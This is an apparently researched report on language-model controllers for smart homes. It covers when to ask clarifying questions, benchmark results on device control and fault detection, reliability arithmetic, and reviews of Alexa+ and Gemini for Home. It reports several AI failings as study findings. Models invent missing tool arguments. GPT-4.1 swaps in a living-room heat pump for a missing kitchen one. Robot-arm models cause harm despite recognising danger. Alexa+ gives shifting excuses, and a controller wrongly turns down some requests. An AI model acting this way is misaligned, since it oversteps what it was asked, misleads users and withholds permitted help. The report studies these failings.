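The simple rule assumes that the answer always leads to the right action. More generally, the value of a question is the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. People mishear questions and give careless answers. If a fraction *ε* of answers would lead to the wrong action, asking reduces the expected loss by only (*p* − *ε*) × *L*. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that learn their users' preferences, models a question in this way, with a fixed penalty for asking and an answer that may be wrong. It also distinguishes asking from better processing of the stored history, because an answer can add information that the history lacks.

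Many assistants instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, which treats the healthy guest and the frail guest the same. Dong and colleagues compared this approach with weighing the value of the answer before asking, using a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. When each question carried a small penalty, weighing the value of the answer scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. The test used models from 2025 and did not involve homes, but the lesson that the threshold should depend on the stakes easily applies to homes too.

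Acting first is often better than asking if the user can easily correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and being corrected. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, an assistant using it asked for clarification less and needed fewer exchanges in total. Acting first works well for setting a light's brightness but poorly for heating a guest's bedroom, because the room takes an hour or more to warm and a guest who is asleep, very young or too polite won't complain.

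The same method also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the unstated ones, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

Without such a method, models tend to ask too little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort on composing an answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar results, including a test in which agents made up missing details for a tool call when they should have asked for them. A designer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will know when to ask about Zoe. (Confirmation prompts before risky commands are a different safeguard, since they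 apply even when the request is clear.)

### Requests such as "make it cozy"

Some requests don't even specify which devices to use. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 40 such requests, including "make it cozy in here" and "help me lower my power bill", in each of three simulated homes. The simplest home had only lights, while the fullest had heating, locks and a robot vacuum cleaner. Twenty people then rated GPT-4's plans, and each plan received five ratings.

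For 47% of the plans the ratings were consistently high. In the home with only lights, GPT-4 answered the request about the power bill by turning off the lights in any room without movement for 15 minutes, and raters liked this. Other plans made no sense. From the raters' comments, King and colleagues identified seven kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Uses an irrelevant device when the home has no suitable one | Tells a smart speaker to stop cleaning |
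| Overlooks a suitable device | Adjusts the lights but not the thermostat to save energy |
| Adds unnecessary devices | Turns on both the television and the speaker |
| Invents a device | Gives orders to a vacuum cleaner the home doesn't have |
| Chooses a poor setting | Sets lights to full brightness whatever the time |
| Chooses a poor sensor | Judges whether anyone is home by movement in the entrance |
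| Chooses an illogical trigger value | Turns the lights off at sunset |

Raters were harshest when the home could not do what the user wanted and the model did something anyway. King and colleagues then built Sasha, a controller that first checks whether any device suits the request, then selects devices and makes a plan. With GPT-4, this cut the share of requests on which the model acted without a suitable device from 16% to about 1%. But it also wrongly turned down about 4% of requests, while the simpler version had turned down none.

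The raters disagreed about another 40% of the plans. When asked to "turn off the thermostat when I don't need it", GPT-4 wrote an automation that turned it off once the living room was comfortable. One rater was very satisfied, while others wanted it off when they were out. Newer models presumably make up fewer devices, but they won't remove disagreement between raters, and anyone who builds a benchmark that scores vague requests has to decide whose answer counts as correct.

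Seven more people tried Sasha in a laboratory furnished as a home. When one of them said "My parents are coming to visit", the system set warm lighting, turned off the television, played jazz, started the coffee machine and the cleaning robot, and opened the curtains. He was impressed that it had "thought of everything". The plan would have suited almost anybody's parents, and nothing in it could have harmed them, since the system had no heating to control. Participants corrected the system after roughly a quarter of their commands.

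In the laboratory, two participants also wanted opposite things from the cleaning robot when they left the house. One wanted it off in case it went wrong while she was away, and the other wanted it to clean. A model could not infer from general knowledge about homes which of these a particular user wanted.

### Dangers that nobody mentioned

A good human helper would notice, without being asked, that the window is open in the room where someone recovering from illness is sleeping. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise such states. Half of its 4,400 records are normal and half are faulty. The records include 2,000 snapshots of 62 devices at one moment. In one faulty snapshot, the air conditioner cools a room while a heater warms it. The other 2,400 records are sequences averaging about 400 events, in which any fault shows only over time. In one, somebody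 leaves the house and the kitchen tap keeps running.

The table shows how often five of the models recognised a faulty record and how often they raised a false alarm about a normal one.

| Model | Faulty snapshots recognised | False alarms, snapshots | Faulty sequences recognised | False alarms, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 6% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 30% | 80% | 59% |
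| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 47% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 42% | 59% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 22% | 84% | 77% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged nearly all the faulty sequences, largely because it flagged most sequences as faulty. Models were also poor at identifying the devices responsible. The best scores were 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences, where 1 means exactly the right set of devices.

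Half the records in the test were faulty, a far higher share than in any real home. If a real fault were present in one check out of a hundred, GPT-5's error rates on snapshots would produce about eight false alarms for each true one. With hourly checks, that is more than one false alarm a day, and a household would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Zou and colleagues made the faulty records by editing normal ones, some of which GPT-5 had written, so real faults may look different. They also asked the models to judge each record, so the test doesn't show whether a controller would notice a fault unprompted while doing something else, such as turning on a lamp. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

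*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models notice danger unprompted, and it used current models. Twelve models controlled a simulated robot arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. In one, the instruction was to close a microwave while a cat sat in the path of the door. The prompt did not mention safety, and the only safe response was to refuse. In a separate run, each model saw the same scene and answered whether the instruction was risky.

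When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra called 89% of the instructions risky. When it controlled the arm, it refused for safety reasons in 57% of runs and caused the harm in 39%. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of the instructions as risky and caused harm in 26% of runs. Across all twelve models, harm was about twice as common when only the picture revealed the danger as when the instruction stated it. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the danger or the potential victim. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30%.

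A home controller reads device states as text and doesn't have to steer a gripper, so its rates could be quite different from a robot's, but it could show the same gap between recognising a danger and acting on it. If somebody tells the controller to turn off the heating upstairs, it may comply without taking into account who is asleep there, even if it would have given the right answer to a direct question. A separate model call that only checks whether the command is safe should catch more of these cases, but it would also raise some false alarms.

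### Residents who disagree

So far William and Jenny have wanted the same thing. *Demo for smart homes*, from the web standards organisation W3C, features two homeowners, Janet and John, who prefer different room temperatures and light colours. The demonstration's rules can look up each owner's preferences, but choosing a setting is harder when both are in the room.

The best temperature for a couple who disagree depends on how discomfort works and what they consider fair, as well as on their preferences. Suppose Janet likes 18 °C and John likes 22 °C. Setting 20 °C seems fair, and it gives the smallest total discomfort if discomfort grows with the square of the gap (2² + 2² = 8, compared with 4² = 16 if either gets their way). But if each is content within one degree of their preference and miserable outside it, 20 °C pleases neither of them, and they would do better to take turns.

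A controller with no explicit policy for disagreements still settles them in some way. If it obeys the latest command, it favours whoever is more persistent. A language model given conflicting requests in its prompt may be biased in less obvious ways. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that training on one user at a time gives a model no means of resolving conflicts, so it may favour the more assertively worded request. It could then follow John's "It's freezing, turn it up" over Janet's "I'd quite like it a little cooler".

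Researchers who build shared assistants often use the prompt to specify what the household wants or whose needs come first. In one scenario from *MAP* (2025), the prompt states that the roommates have agreed on 70 °F (21 °C) as the normal temperature. In another, a care robot must serve residents with conflicting needs in alphabetical order. This rule is easy to predict and check, but it ignores need, so a frail resident whose name comes last in the alphabet would always be served last. *Negotiating Comfort* (2025) left more to the models, which played family members with different heating preferences, but the researchers still had to supply a table of sensible temperatures because in early trials the model could suggest 1 or 100 degrees.

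One person can also have conflicting wishes. The IoTGPT paper describes a user who values both a comfortable temperature and quiet, which conflict if cooling the room means running a noisy fan. The record of this user's preferences includes both but doesn't rank them.

### The judgement inside a rule

Rule-based automation also faces the judgement problem. A rule that keeps the dining room at 17 °C every night implies a judgement that guests' comfort on one night in ten isn't worth a second rule, though the rule's author may never have thought of it that way. King and colleagues say the intelligence in fixed routines is really that of the user who wrote them.

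Horvitz points out that even a threshold somebody sets directly implies a view of how bad the possible outcomes are. If a household tells its controller to ask whenever it is less than 80% sure, it is treating an error as five times as bad as a question, because the chance of error at the threshold is 0.2, and 0.2 × 5 = 1. If it uses that threshold throughout the house, it is treating a wrongly lit porch as just as bad as a cold bedroom for a convalescent.

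Rules and models differ in who makes the judgement, when, and with what information. Jenny knows who Zoe is, and when she writes a rule, she can discuss it with William and both can read it afterwards. But she can't foresee every visitor, and a rule she wrote for the week of the operation will keep heating the whole house after the relative has gone home. Many rules are also manufacturer's defaults, written by someone who has never met the household. A model decides later, with Friday's calendar and the current temperature available, but it fills the gaps with what is typical of other households, and the couple may never learn what it assumed.

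The controller can save the answer to a question as a rule. If Jenny says that Zoe is her sister and feels the cold, the controller can save an instruction to heat the spare room to 21 °C whenever Zoe stays. Jenny has then made the judgement herself, and the controller does not need to ask again on the next visit unless something has changed, such as Zoe bringing a baby.

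## Measuring how often a model controller gets the action right

Many requests need no judgement. If somebody asks for the spare-room thermostat to be set to 20 °C, only one result is right, and a tester can count how often a controller produces it. Running thousands of such tests on real boilers would be slow and expensive, so most published measurements come from simulated homes, which are programs that record the state of every room and device and update it when a model sends a command.

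### How a simulated home scores an agent

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, includes a request to turn on all the kitchen lights that are off and set them to 70% brightness. The software loads a home with four such lights. The agent, meaning the model and its tools, receives the request and a list of rooms and devices, but not the devices' settings. It queries the kitchen to find the lights, then queries each light for its state and the commands it accepts. One is a combined fan and light, which needs a differently worded command. The agent then sends eight commands, two for each light, and tells the user it has finished.

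The scoring program ignores the agent's report of success, so a false report can't help it pass. The program compares the home's record from before the first tool call with the record after the last one and lists every setting that changed. The agent passes if all four lights are on at 70% and no other device has changed. Without the check on other devices, an agent could pass by setting every light in the house to 70%.

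For an automation, the program checks that the new rule would trigger at the right times or in the right device states, and that it would have the right effects. When the correct response is an answer or a clarifying question, another model, GPT-5, grades the wording. People who checked 200 of its grades agreed with 98% of them.

SimuHome, from Seo and colleagues, adds a check against lucky guesses. On most tasks, the agent fails if it acts without first looking up the room, even if the final state is right. SimuHome can also run its clock forward to show what a scheduled command does.

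A simulator can mark a sensible action wrong. GPT-4.1 passed only 44% of SimuHome's feasible vague requests, such as complaints that a room was too dry. In some of the failures, GPT-4.1 had told a lamp to brighten over two or three seconds, but SimuHome checked the brightness immediately, before the lamp had finished. When Seo and colleagues waited three seconds before checking, the score rose to 62%.

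### Single commands, automations and larger homes

SMH-Bench tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent had to query the home for settings and commands, as in the kitchen example. In the other, the prompt contained this information and the model had to give its whole answer at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in both.

| Kind of request | Example | Agent queries the home | Everything in the prompt |
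|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | Put the bedroom fan into blowing mode | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Several devices | Set all lights above 80% brightness to 40% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Vague | The room is too dark | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| Automation | At 2 p.m., if the kitchen is above 35 °C, start the vacuum | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Follow-up | Turn on the speaker too | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Stored preference | Time to sleep | 86.0% | 88.0% |
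| Question | How many fan-lights are on? | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| All tasks | | 85.2% | 83.5% |

Scores were 30 points lower on automations than on single commands, a gap that the average does not show. No model scored above 70.7% on automations in either version. This weakness is especially serious because a faulty automation keeps running.

Some failures happened after the agent had understood the request. One user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected a person. The agent inspected the sensors repeatedly, asked the user to confirm a detail and never created the rule. In another case, the agent found the right water heater and command but supplied only one of the three required values.

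Scores were lower in larger homes. The simple homes had five or six devices on average, the medium ones 35, and the single complex home had 135 devices in 31 rooms. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to query the home, it completed 90.2% of tasks in the simple homes, 81.2% in the medium ones and 78.6% in the complex one. Its score on single commands hardly changed (96.0%, 91.1% and 93.3%). Most of the loss came from requests involving several devices, where its score fell from 95.2% in simple homes to about 74% in the others. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the same kind of request fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. All the complex tasks used the same house, so the exact figures could reflect its peculiarities, but a designer should test in a home with as many devices as the customer's.

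Being able to query the home helped weaker models more than stronger ones. It raised the average score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 15 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by one. It helped most with vague requests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3%. It often lowered scores on automations. GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3%, and more of its failures were rules with no trigger. Each extra step is another chance to stop early or make a mistake, and some agents used up their tool calls inspecting the home. One agent, allowed ten calls to prepare a reception room for guests, had adjusted only one lamp when it ran out.

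### Scheduled commands that fail silently

SimuHome also found that agents were worst at scheduling actions for later. Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents on 600 tasks covering six kinds of request, each in a feasible and an infeasible form. The table gives success rates and average completion times on the feasible tasks for GPT-5.1, the strongest model overall, and GPT-4.1, the strongest that did not reason at length before answering.

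| Feasible request | GPT-4.1 | Time | GPT-5.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98% | 8 s | 100% | 36 s |
| Explicit command | 84% | 23 s | 86% | 79 s |
| Vague request | 44% | 24 s | 80% | 109 s |
| Action at a set time | 50% | 27 s | 60% | 121 s |
| Action when an appliance finishes | 46% | 29 s | 72% | 135 s |
| Two appliances coordinated | 34% | 30 s | 56% | 113 s |

Seo and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with scheduling to missing feedback. In more than 40% of the successful runs on explicit commands, the agent recovered after an error message. SimuHome sends no such message when a scheduled command fails, so an agent that sets an air conditioner's fan speed without first switching the unit on gets no sign of the mistake.

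One test of this explanation used the 85 feasible scheduling tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed. First, the simulator prompted the agent every five minutes, up to and including the scheduled time, to review its plan and inspect the home. The agent corrected 7 of the 85 failures. Then a program with access to the correct answer notified the agent at the scheduled time that the device was not in the expected state, and the agent corrected 52.

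The model could fix most of its mistakes once something else had detected them, but it was very poor at detecting them itself. A real home has no program that holds the correct answer, and Seo and colleagues treat the result with outside detection as an upper limit. Part of the benefit should still be available, because ordinary code can check whether a scheduled command took effect and pass any error back to the model. But it can't detect that the model picked the wrong time. Of the 85 failures, such code would catch some of the 34 that involved the wrong device, the wrong command or a missing step, and probably none of the 21 that were miscalculated times.

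Missing feedback is only part of the explanation. Seo and colleagues trained two smaller models on 204 successful runs, but neither got better at coordinating two appliances, which requires a new calculation each time.

### Response times

GPT-5.1 took over 100 seconds on average for vague requests and for every kind of feasible scheduling. A two-minute delay doesn't matter when a controller is arranging Friday's heating on Monday, but it is far too long for turning on a light. Even with GPT-4.1's 23 seconds for an explicit command, most people would use the switch instead. The explicit commands often covered two rooms and several settings, so a plain "turn on the lamp" should be quicker. The times also include the delay of reaching each model over the internet.

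Reasoning accounts for much of the response time, but turning it off reduces accuracy. In SMH-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 7.3 points without reasoning when it could query the home and 18.3 points when it couldn't. A controller could reserve reasoning for requests that involve a future time, where GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4.1 by 10 to 26 points. On explicit commands, GPT-5.1 was only two points better and took more than three times as long.

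### The models of late 2026

*SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, revised 19 November) is the most recent large test. It covers homes, cars and phones, and 1,281 of its 2,560 tasks take place in homes. Its tasks differ somewhat from those in SMH-Bench, so the two tests' scores can't be compared directly.

| Model | Home tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% |
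| GPT-6 Astra | 79.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% |

GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Terra, although it is a far more capable model in most respects. One reason is that Astra did very badly on requests to list all the devices that meet some description. Zhu and colleagues examined 132 of these failures and found that 129 contained the correct list along with an extra answer, as if someone who asked which rooms were warmer than the hall were first told the hall's temperature. A household would hardly call that a failure, so Astra's score of 79.2% somewhat understates how useful it would be.

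Most of Astra's remaining failures were on complicated requests. It misunderstood the task or failed to coordinate its parts in 75% of its failures across the three settings. Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest models operated individual devices reliably.

On a separate set of 314 tasks, Astra's score fell by 36 points, to about 45%, when the researchers replaced precise instructions with everyday hints. For example, "Set brightness to 20%" became "make the bedroom light a little dimmer", but the target was still 20%. No controller could reliably guess that figure, so this part of the test measures the judgement problem as much as the model's skill. Adding irrelevant remarks to a request, such as a comment that the lamp looks old-fashioned, made little difference.

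The small models at the bottom of the table matter to owners who want to keep everything on a computer in the house. Several even smaller models completed under 6% of the home tasks, often because they couldn't follow the format for calling tools. The comparison is a little unfair to small models because Zhu and colleagues limited the models they ran on their own machines to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per reply and allowed the commercial ones 16,384.

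### Requests that cannot be carried out

People ask for things that their homes can't do, such as turning on a humidifier in a room that has none. A good controller explains the problem and leaves everything else alone. Model controllers did this badly in 2025. For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated over 170,000 requests for 100 simulated homes, including many requests for missing devices or functions. They tested each model with and without four worked examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of requests that GPT-4o handled entirely correctly.

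| Request | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| One device, feasible | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| One device, infeasible | 79.1% | 87.1% |
| Several devices, all feasible | 13.9% | 45.7% |
| Several devices, all infeasible | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Several devices, some infeasible | 2.1% | 23.4% |

The rise from 0.0% to 61.9% was probably in large part a matter of format rather than a new ability. Even without examples, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 55% on the individual operations in those requests, so it was recognising many of the missing devices but not reporting all of them in the required format. HomeBench compared the text of the model's commands with a reference answer, and in one case GPT-4o was marked wrong because it had put quotation marks around the name of a heating mode. A simulator that checks the final state of the home avoids some of these spurious failures.

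Long requests were also hard because each added operation was another chance for error. When given examples, o3-mini was the best model on requests that mixed feasible and infeasible parts. Its F1 score on individual operations was 86%, but it got only 38% of whole requests right. These requests averaged about six operations, and 0.86⁶ is about 0.40, so errors on single operations are enough to explain the low share of whole requests it got right. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reran HomeBench's multi-device tasks on newer models and reports an F1 score of 89.9% for the best, Grok 4.1. The share of requests it completed in full would be lower for the same reason.

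Newer models handle impossible requests much better. In SynthDCB, GPT-6 Astra correctly handled 89% of infeasible requests and 97% of partly feasible ones, where it had to do what it could and report the rest. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92% and 96%. These figures include cars and phones as well as homes.

GPT-4.1 had particular difficulty with contradictory times. In SimuHome, a user might ask for a light "in eight minutes from now, which will be 11:25 AM" when the time in eight minutes will not be 11:25. GPT-4.1 caught 12% of these contradictions, and in nearly all the other cases it scheduled the action without detecting the conflict. GPT-5.1 caught all of them. When GPT-4.1 did detect a problem, it sometimes tried a workaround. For example, when asked to warm a kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, it turned on the one in the living room.

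### Calendars

A controller that heats the spare room for Zoe has to read a calendar correctly, and one that manages the calendar also has to choose between events that clash. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice with ten invented office workers. Each model made 104 decisions per worker over a simulated year. In the main test, the model could accept one of five overlapping events at each decision. It was not told the worker's priorities, but it could see the outcomes of its last 20 decisions and learn from them.

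GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 80% for picking at random. It barely learned over the year, as its error rate was only about 9% lower, in relative terms, in the last quarter than in the first. Showing models a longer history did not reliably help. Li, Kim and colleagues trained a model to keep a short written list of the user's priorities and revise it after each decision, which cut the error rate by 55% compared with the best alternative. Their training and test calendars came from the same generator, so the gain may be smaller for a real person.

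Priorities in family calendars differ from those in office ones, and GPT-5 is now an old model, but the result still counts against the assumption that a controller will learn a household's preferences just from what people accept and decline. The household can also read and correct a written list.

Models are more reliable at the mechanical side of calendar work. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. The models behaved more consistently on the four calendar tasks than on any other group of tasks. These four involved creating events, finding free times and detecting conflicts.

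### The same request, repeated

An average success rate doesn't show whether a controller keeps failing on the same requests or fails on different ones each time. Suppose two controllers each succeed on 80% of attempts at ten household requests. The first always succeeds on eight of them and always fails on the other two. The second has an 80% chance of success on each. A family soon learns which two requests to avoid with the first controller, but any request to the second may fail.

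The measure pass^k distinguishes the two controllers. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all of *k* attempts, averaged over the tasks. For three attempts, the first controller has a pass^3 of 80% and the second has 0.8³, or 51%. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it to distinguish what an agent can do from what it does every time. A different measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, so an unreliable agent can still score highly on it.

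If a tester runs a task *n* times and sees *c* successes, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With eight successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same eight successes to calculate pass^8, which is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row would all have a good experience. That reads too much into ten trials. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, about 17%. The formula gives the right answer on average over many sets of ten trials, but a single set can give only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A tester who cares about eight successes in a row needs far more than ten trials of each task.

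Few published figures show how consistently home controllers succeed when a task is repeated. SynthDCB ran many of its models three times on each task, but its main score is the average over single attempts. Outside the home, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) had agents attempt multi-stage analytical tasks three times each. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%. Rivkin and colleagues' repeated runs of SAGE showed the same pattern in a home.

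An agent can also reach the same result in different ways, or at different speeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes, its sequence of actions and its use of time and money separately. Yagubyan compared the actions in every pair of runs on two scales from 0 to 1. The average was 0.87 for whether the agent called the same tools in the same order, and 0.69 for how many of the arguments matched. On the second scale, a run that sets the spare room to 20 °C and one that sets it to 21 °C score 1/3, because they share one of three different arguments (the room and the two temperatures).

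On tasks where a model consistently used the same tools in the same order, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% on other tasks. Differences in the tools' arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That may be true of search phrases and email text, which made up much of the variation in his tasks, but it isn't true of heating, where the argument is the temperature.

The final message to the user had the same wording in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the tool calls were identical. An automatic test of a home controller should therefore check the commands and the state of the devices rather than the wording of the message.

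### What a success rate means over a day

A controller that gets 98% of commands right will still fail at least once on about one day in three, if a household gives it 20 commands a day and the failures are independent. The chance of a day without any failure is 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

| Success per command | Days with at least one failure, at 20 commands a day |
|---|---|
| 94% | 71% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 99% | 18% |
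| 99.9% | 2% |

The controller would have to get about 99.8% of commands right to keep bad days to one a month. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94% of single commands right in SMH-Bench, far below that, though the benchmark includes requests that few people make every day, such as renaming a sensor.

Failures in a real home are unlikely to be independent. At 98%, the household would average 0.4 failures a day. If they all came from an internet outage that stopped every command for one day in fifty, only 2% of days would include a failure. If no two failures fell on the same day, 40% would. One in three is a reasonable guess between these, but a log of the household's commands would give a better estimate.

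Some failures also matter more than others. A lamp that stays off is a minor inconvenience, but a door that unlocks when nobody asked could be much more serious. In its evaluation of IoTGPT, *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* counts tasks with a missing command separately from tasks with an extra one. A single success rate combines the two, so a buyer should want both counts.

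### What simulated homes leave out

In SMH-Bench, batteries never run flat, bulbs never drop off the network, and a valid command always takes effect. SimuHome uses deliberately simple equations for how rooms warm and cool. Real homes would add failures that the model doesn't cause but might handle badly. Zhu and colleagues warn that their results "do not establish readiness for real-world autonomous device control", and name locks and heating among the systems that need separate safety checks.

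Most of the tests also use written requests, so they leave out speech recognition errors and anything people convey by pointing. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on recorded speech with a picture or video of the room. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 81% of requests that named the device and 73% of all requests, which included ones such as "turn that off" said while pointing. It did worst, at 57%, when it had to identify the speaker to know which room "my room" meant. People scored 82% overall on the same test, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

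SMH-Bench, SimuHome and SynthDCB compare models only with other models, which is the most serious gap for anyone choosing between a model and rules. None of them tests a template matcher on the same requests. It would presumably handle phrases it knows almost perfectly but fail on requests such as "the room is too dark". For automations, the nearest comparison is the earlier finding that people wrote a given set of rules correctly about 80% of the time. That is better than the 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the tasks were different and probably easier. A direct comparison would require giving people and models the same automations to write and scoring both in the same simulated home.

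The models in these tests also go out of date quickly, and newer ones are not always better. On SynthDCB's home tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra scored almost six points below the older GPT-5.6 Terra. All these tests use the researchers' own prompts and tools, whereas a product such as Alexa+ or Gemini for Home surrounds its model with other software, which could raise or lower its reliability.

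## What users of Alexa+ and Gemini for Home met, and what it did to their trust

Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ in March 2025, and Google started replacing its older assistant with Gemini for Home that October. Most accounts of how the two behave in real homes come from reviewers and forum users. They can't show how often something goes wrong, but they describe faults that simulated homes leave out and show how people react.

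### A coffee routine that kept failing

In December 2025 Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who covers smart homes for The Verge, described asking Alexa+ to make a coffee with her Bosch machine, for which she had a saved routine. Alexa+ replied that it couldn't do that. In her article, which Digitpatrox reposted as *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), she writes that the routine had been unreliable since she upgraded from the old Alexa, and that she got a different excuse almost every time.

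She had also named Alexa+ her smart home software pick of the year. When she said "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", it adjusted the lights and the thermostat. It handled her calendar better than the old Alexa did, and she found routines much easier to create by voice than in the app, though they then ran less reliably.

Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, explained why a more capable assistant might fail at an easier job. Unlike the old template matchers, a language model accepts almost any phrasing, so it has more chances to misread a request, and its responses vary partly at random. It must then write a complete function call in exactly the right form, where it can make another mistake.

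This explanation suits "dimmer and warmer" better than the coffee. Running a saved routine should take only one call containing the routine's name. The model may have failed to connect her words with the routine and tried to operate the machine directly, or the link between Amazon's and Bosch's services may have been faulty. The changing excuses suggest the model was at least part of the problem, but they don't prove it, because a model can generate different excuses from the same error message.

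Riedl thought a company could remove the randomness, but the same assistant would then be worse at conversation and bedtime stories, which Amazon and Google also advertise. Both companies have tried to avoid this trade-off by using several models. Anish Kattukaran, who runs Google's smart home products, told Tuohy that a tightly constrained system controlled the home while the more powerful Gemini Live handled open conversation. Riedl's remedy is also incomplete, because SAGE's results still varied between runs with the randomness set to zero.

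### How accurate the older assistants really were

Dhruv Jain, who studies smart home assistants at the University of Michigan, had also found the newer ones less reliable. He told Tuohy that they would never match the old technology's accuracy on basic commands. He thought the question was whether high accuracy and a wider range of abilities were worth more than "a 100 percent accurate non-probabilistic model".

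That figure overstates how accurate the old assistants were. Tuohy herself writes that they would generally turn on the lights "provided you used precise nomenclature". Even a perfect template matcher is accurate only on phrases it recognises, and the actual assistants also misheard people and lost their internet connections.

Suppose an old assistant gets every recognised phrase right and everything else wrong. An experienced user who has spent years learning the phrases might use them for 99% of requests, and a visiting grandparent for 60%. If a model controller replaced it and got 94% of both people's requests right, about the best score for single commands in SMH-Bench, the grandparent's failures would fall from 40 to six per hundred requests, while the experienced user's would rise from one to six.

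Two users could describe their experience honestly and disagree completely about whether the new assistant was an improvement. This may be why some of the most annoyed users are long-standing ones. Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and play the radio. Its limited understanding had often irritated him, but he only needed it to do those tasks, not to be profound. He turned Alexa+ off after a week, as he recounts in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026).

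The old assistants had also changed by the time people compared them with the new ones. Google removed features from Google Assistant in 2024 and 2025, and some users suspect it did this to make Gemini look better. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) confirms the removals but not the motive. A reviewer who remembers an assistant that always worked may be comparing the new assistant with the old one as it was in 2019.

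### What the favourable reviews describe

The most detailed favourable account is Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. It describes the home experience of one writer, Dan Wroclawski, and isn't a laboratory test. Wroclawski has more than 70 connected devices and had started moving his home to other systems because the old Alexa had become so unreliable.

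One Alexa+ user could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering that it was named "kitchen sink light". When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. The old Alexa had regularly misunderstood his five-year-old son, who pauses and repeats words, but Alexa+ understood him almost every time. It also easily added a calendar event for the first and third Tuesdays of every month.

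Wroclawski asked Alexa+ for a routine that would turn on the backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night. Alexa+ created one that ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. He hadn't specified these hours but was happy with them, though another household might consider 10 p.m. evening.

His complaints were mostly about inconsistency. For weeks Alexa+ could not operate a motorised kitchen curtain that he had added to the Alexa app, and then one day it could. Apple's much simpler Siri had controlled the curtain all along. Alexa+ recalled his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly when he first saved it, but two weeks later it needed several prompts to find it.

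When he ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got both addresses wrong, although it gave his correct home address when he asked for it. This looks like the kind of mistake Riedl described, in which an assistant has the right information but puts the wrong argument into a function call. In a home, the same mistake could set the requested temperature in the wrong room.

Wroclawski nevertheless stopped moving his home away from Alexa and began talking to his speakers much more. Other early reviewers were harsher. A New York Times review, as summarised by 9to5Mac, found the conversation more fluid but reported serious reliability problems, even with basic commands.

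Gemini for Home had a similar start. Some users found it less helpful than the assistant it replaced, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*. Complaints continued into the following summer, when TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported that users were criticising an update that added voice features while other features were still missing or broken.

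### The watches that reported success

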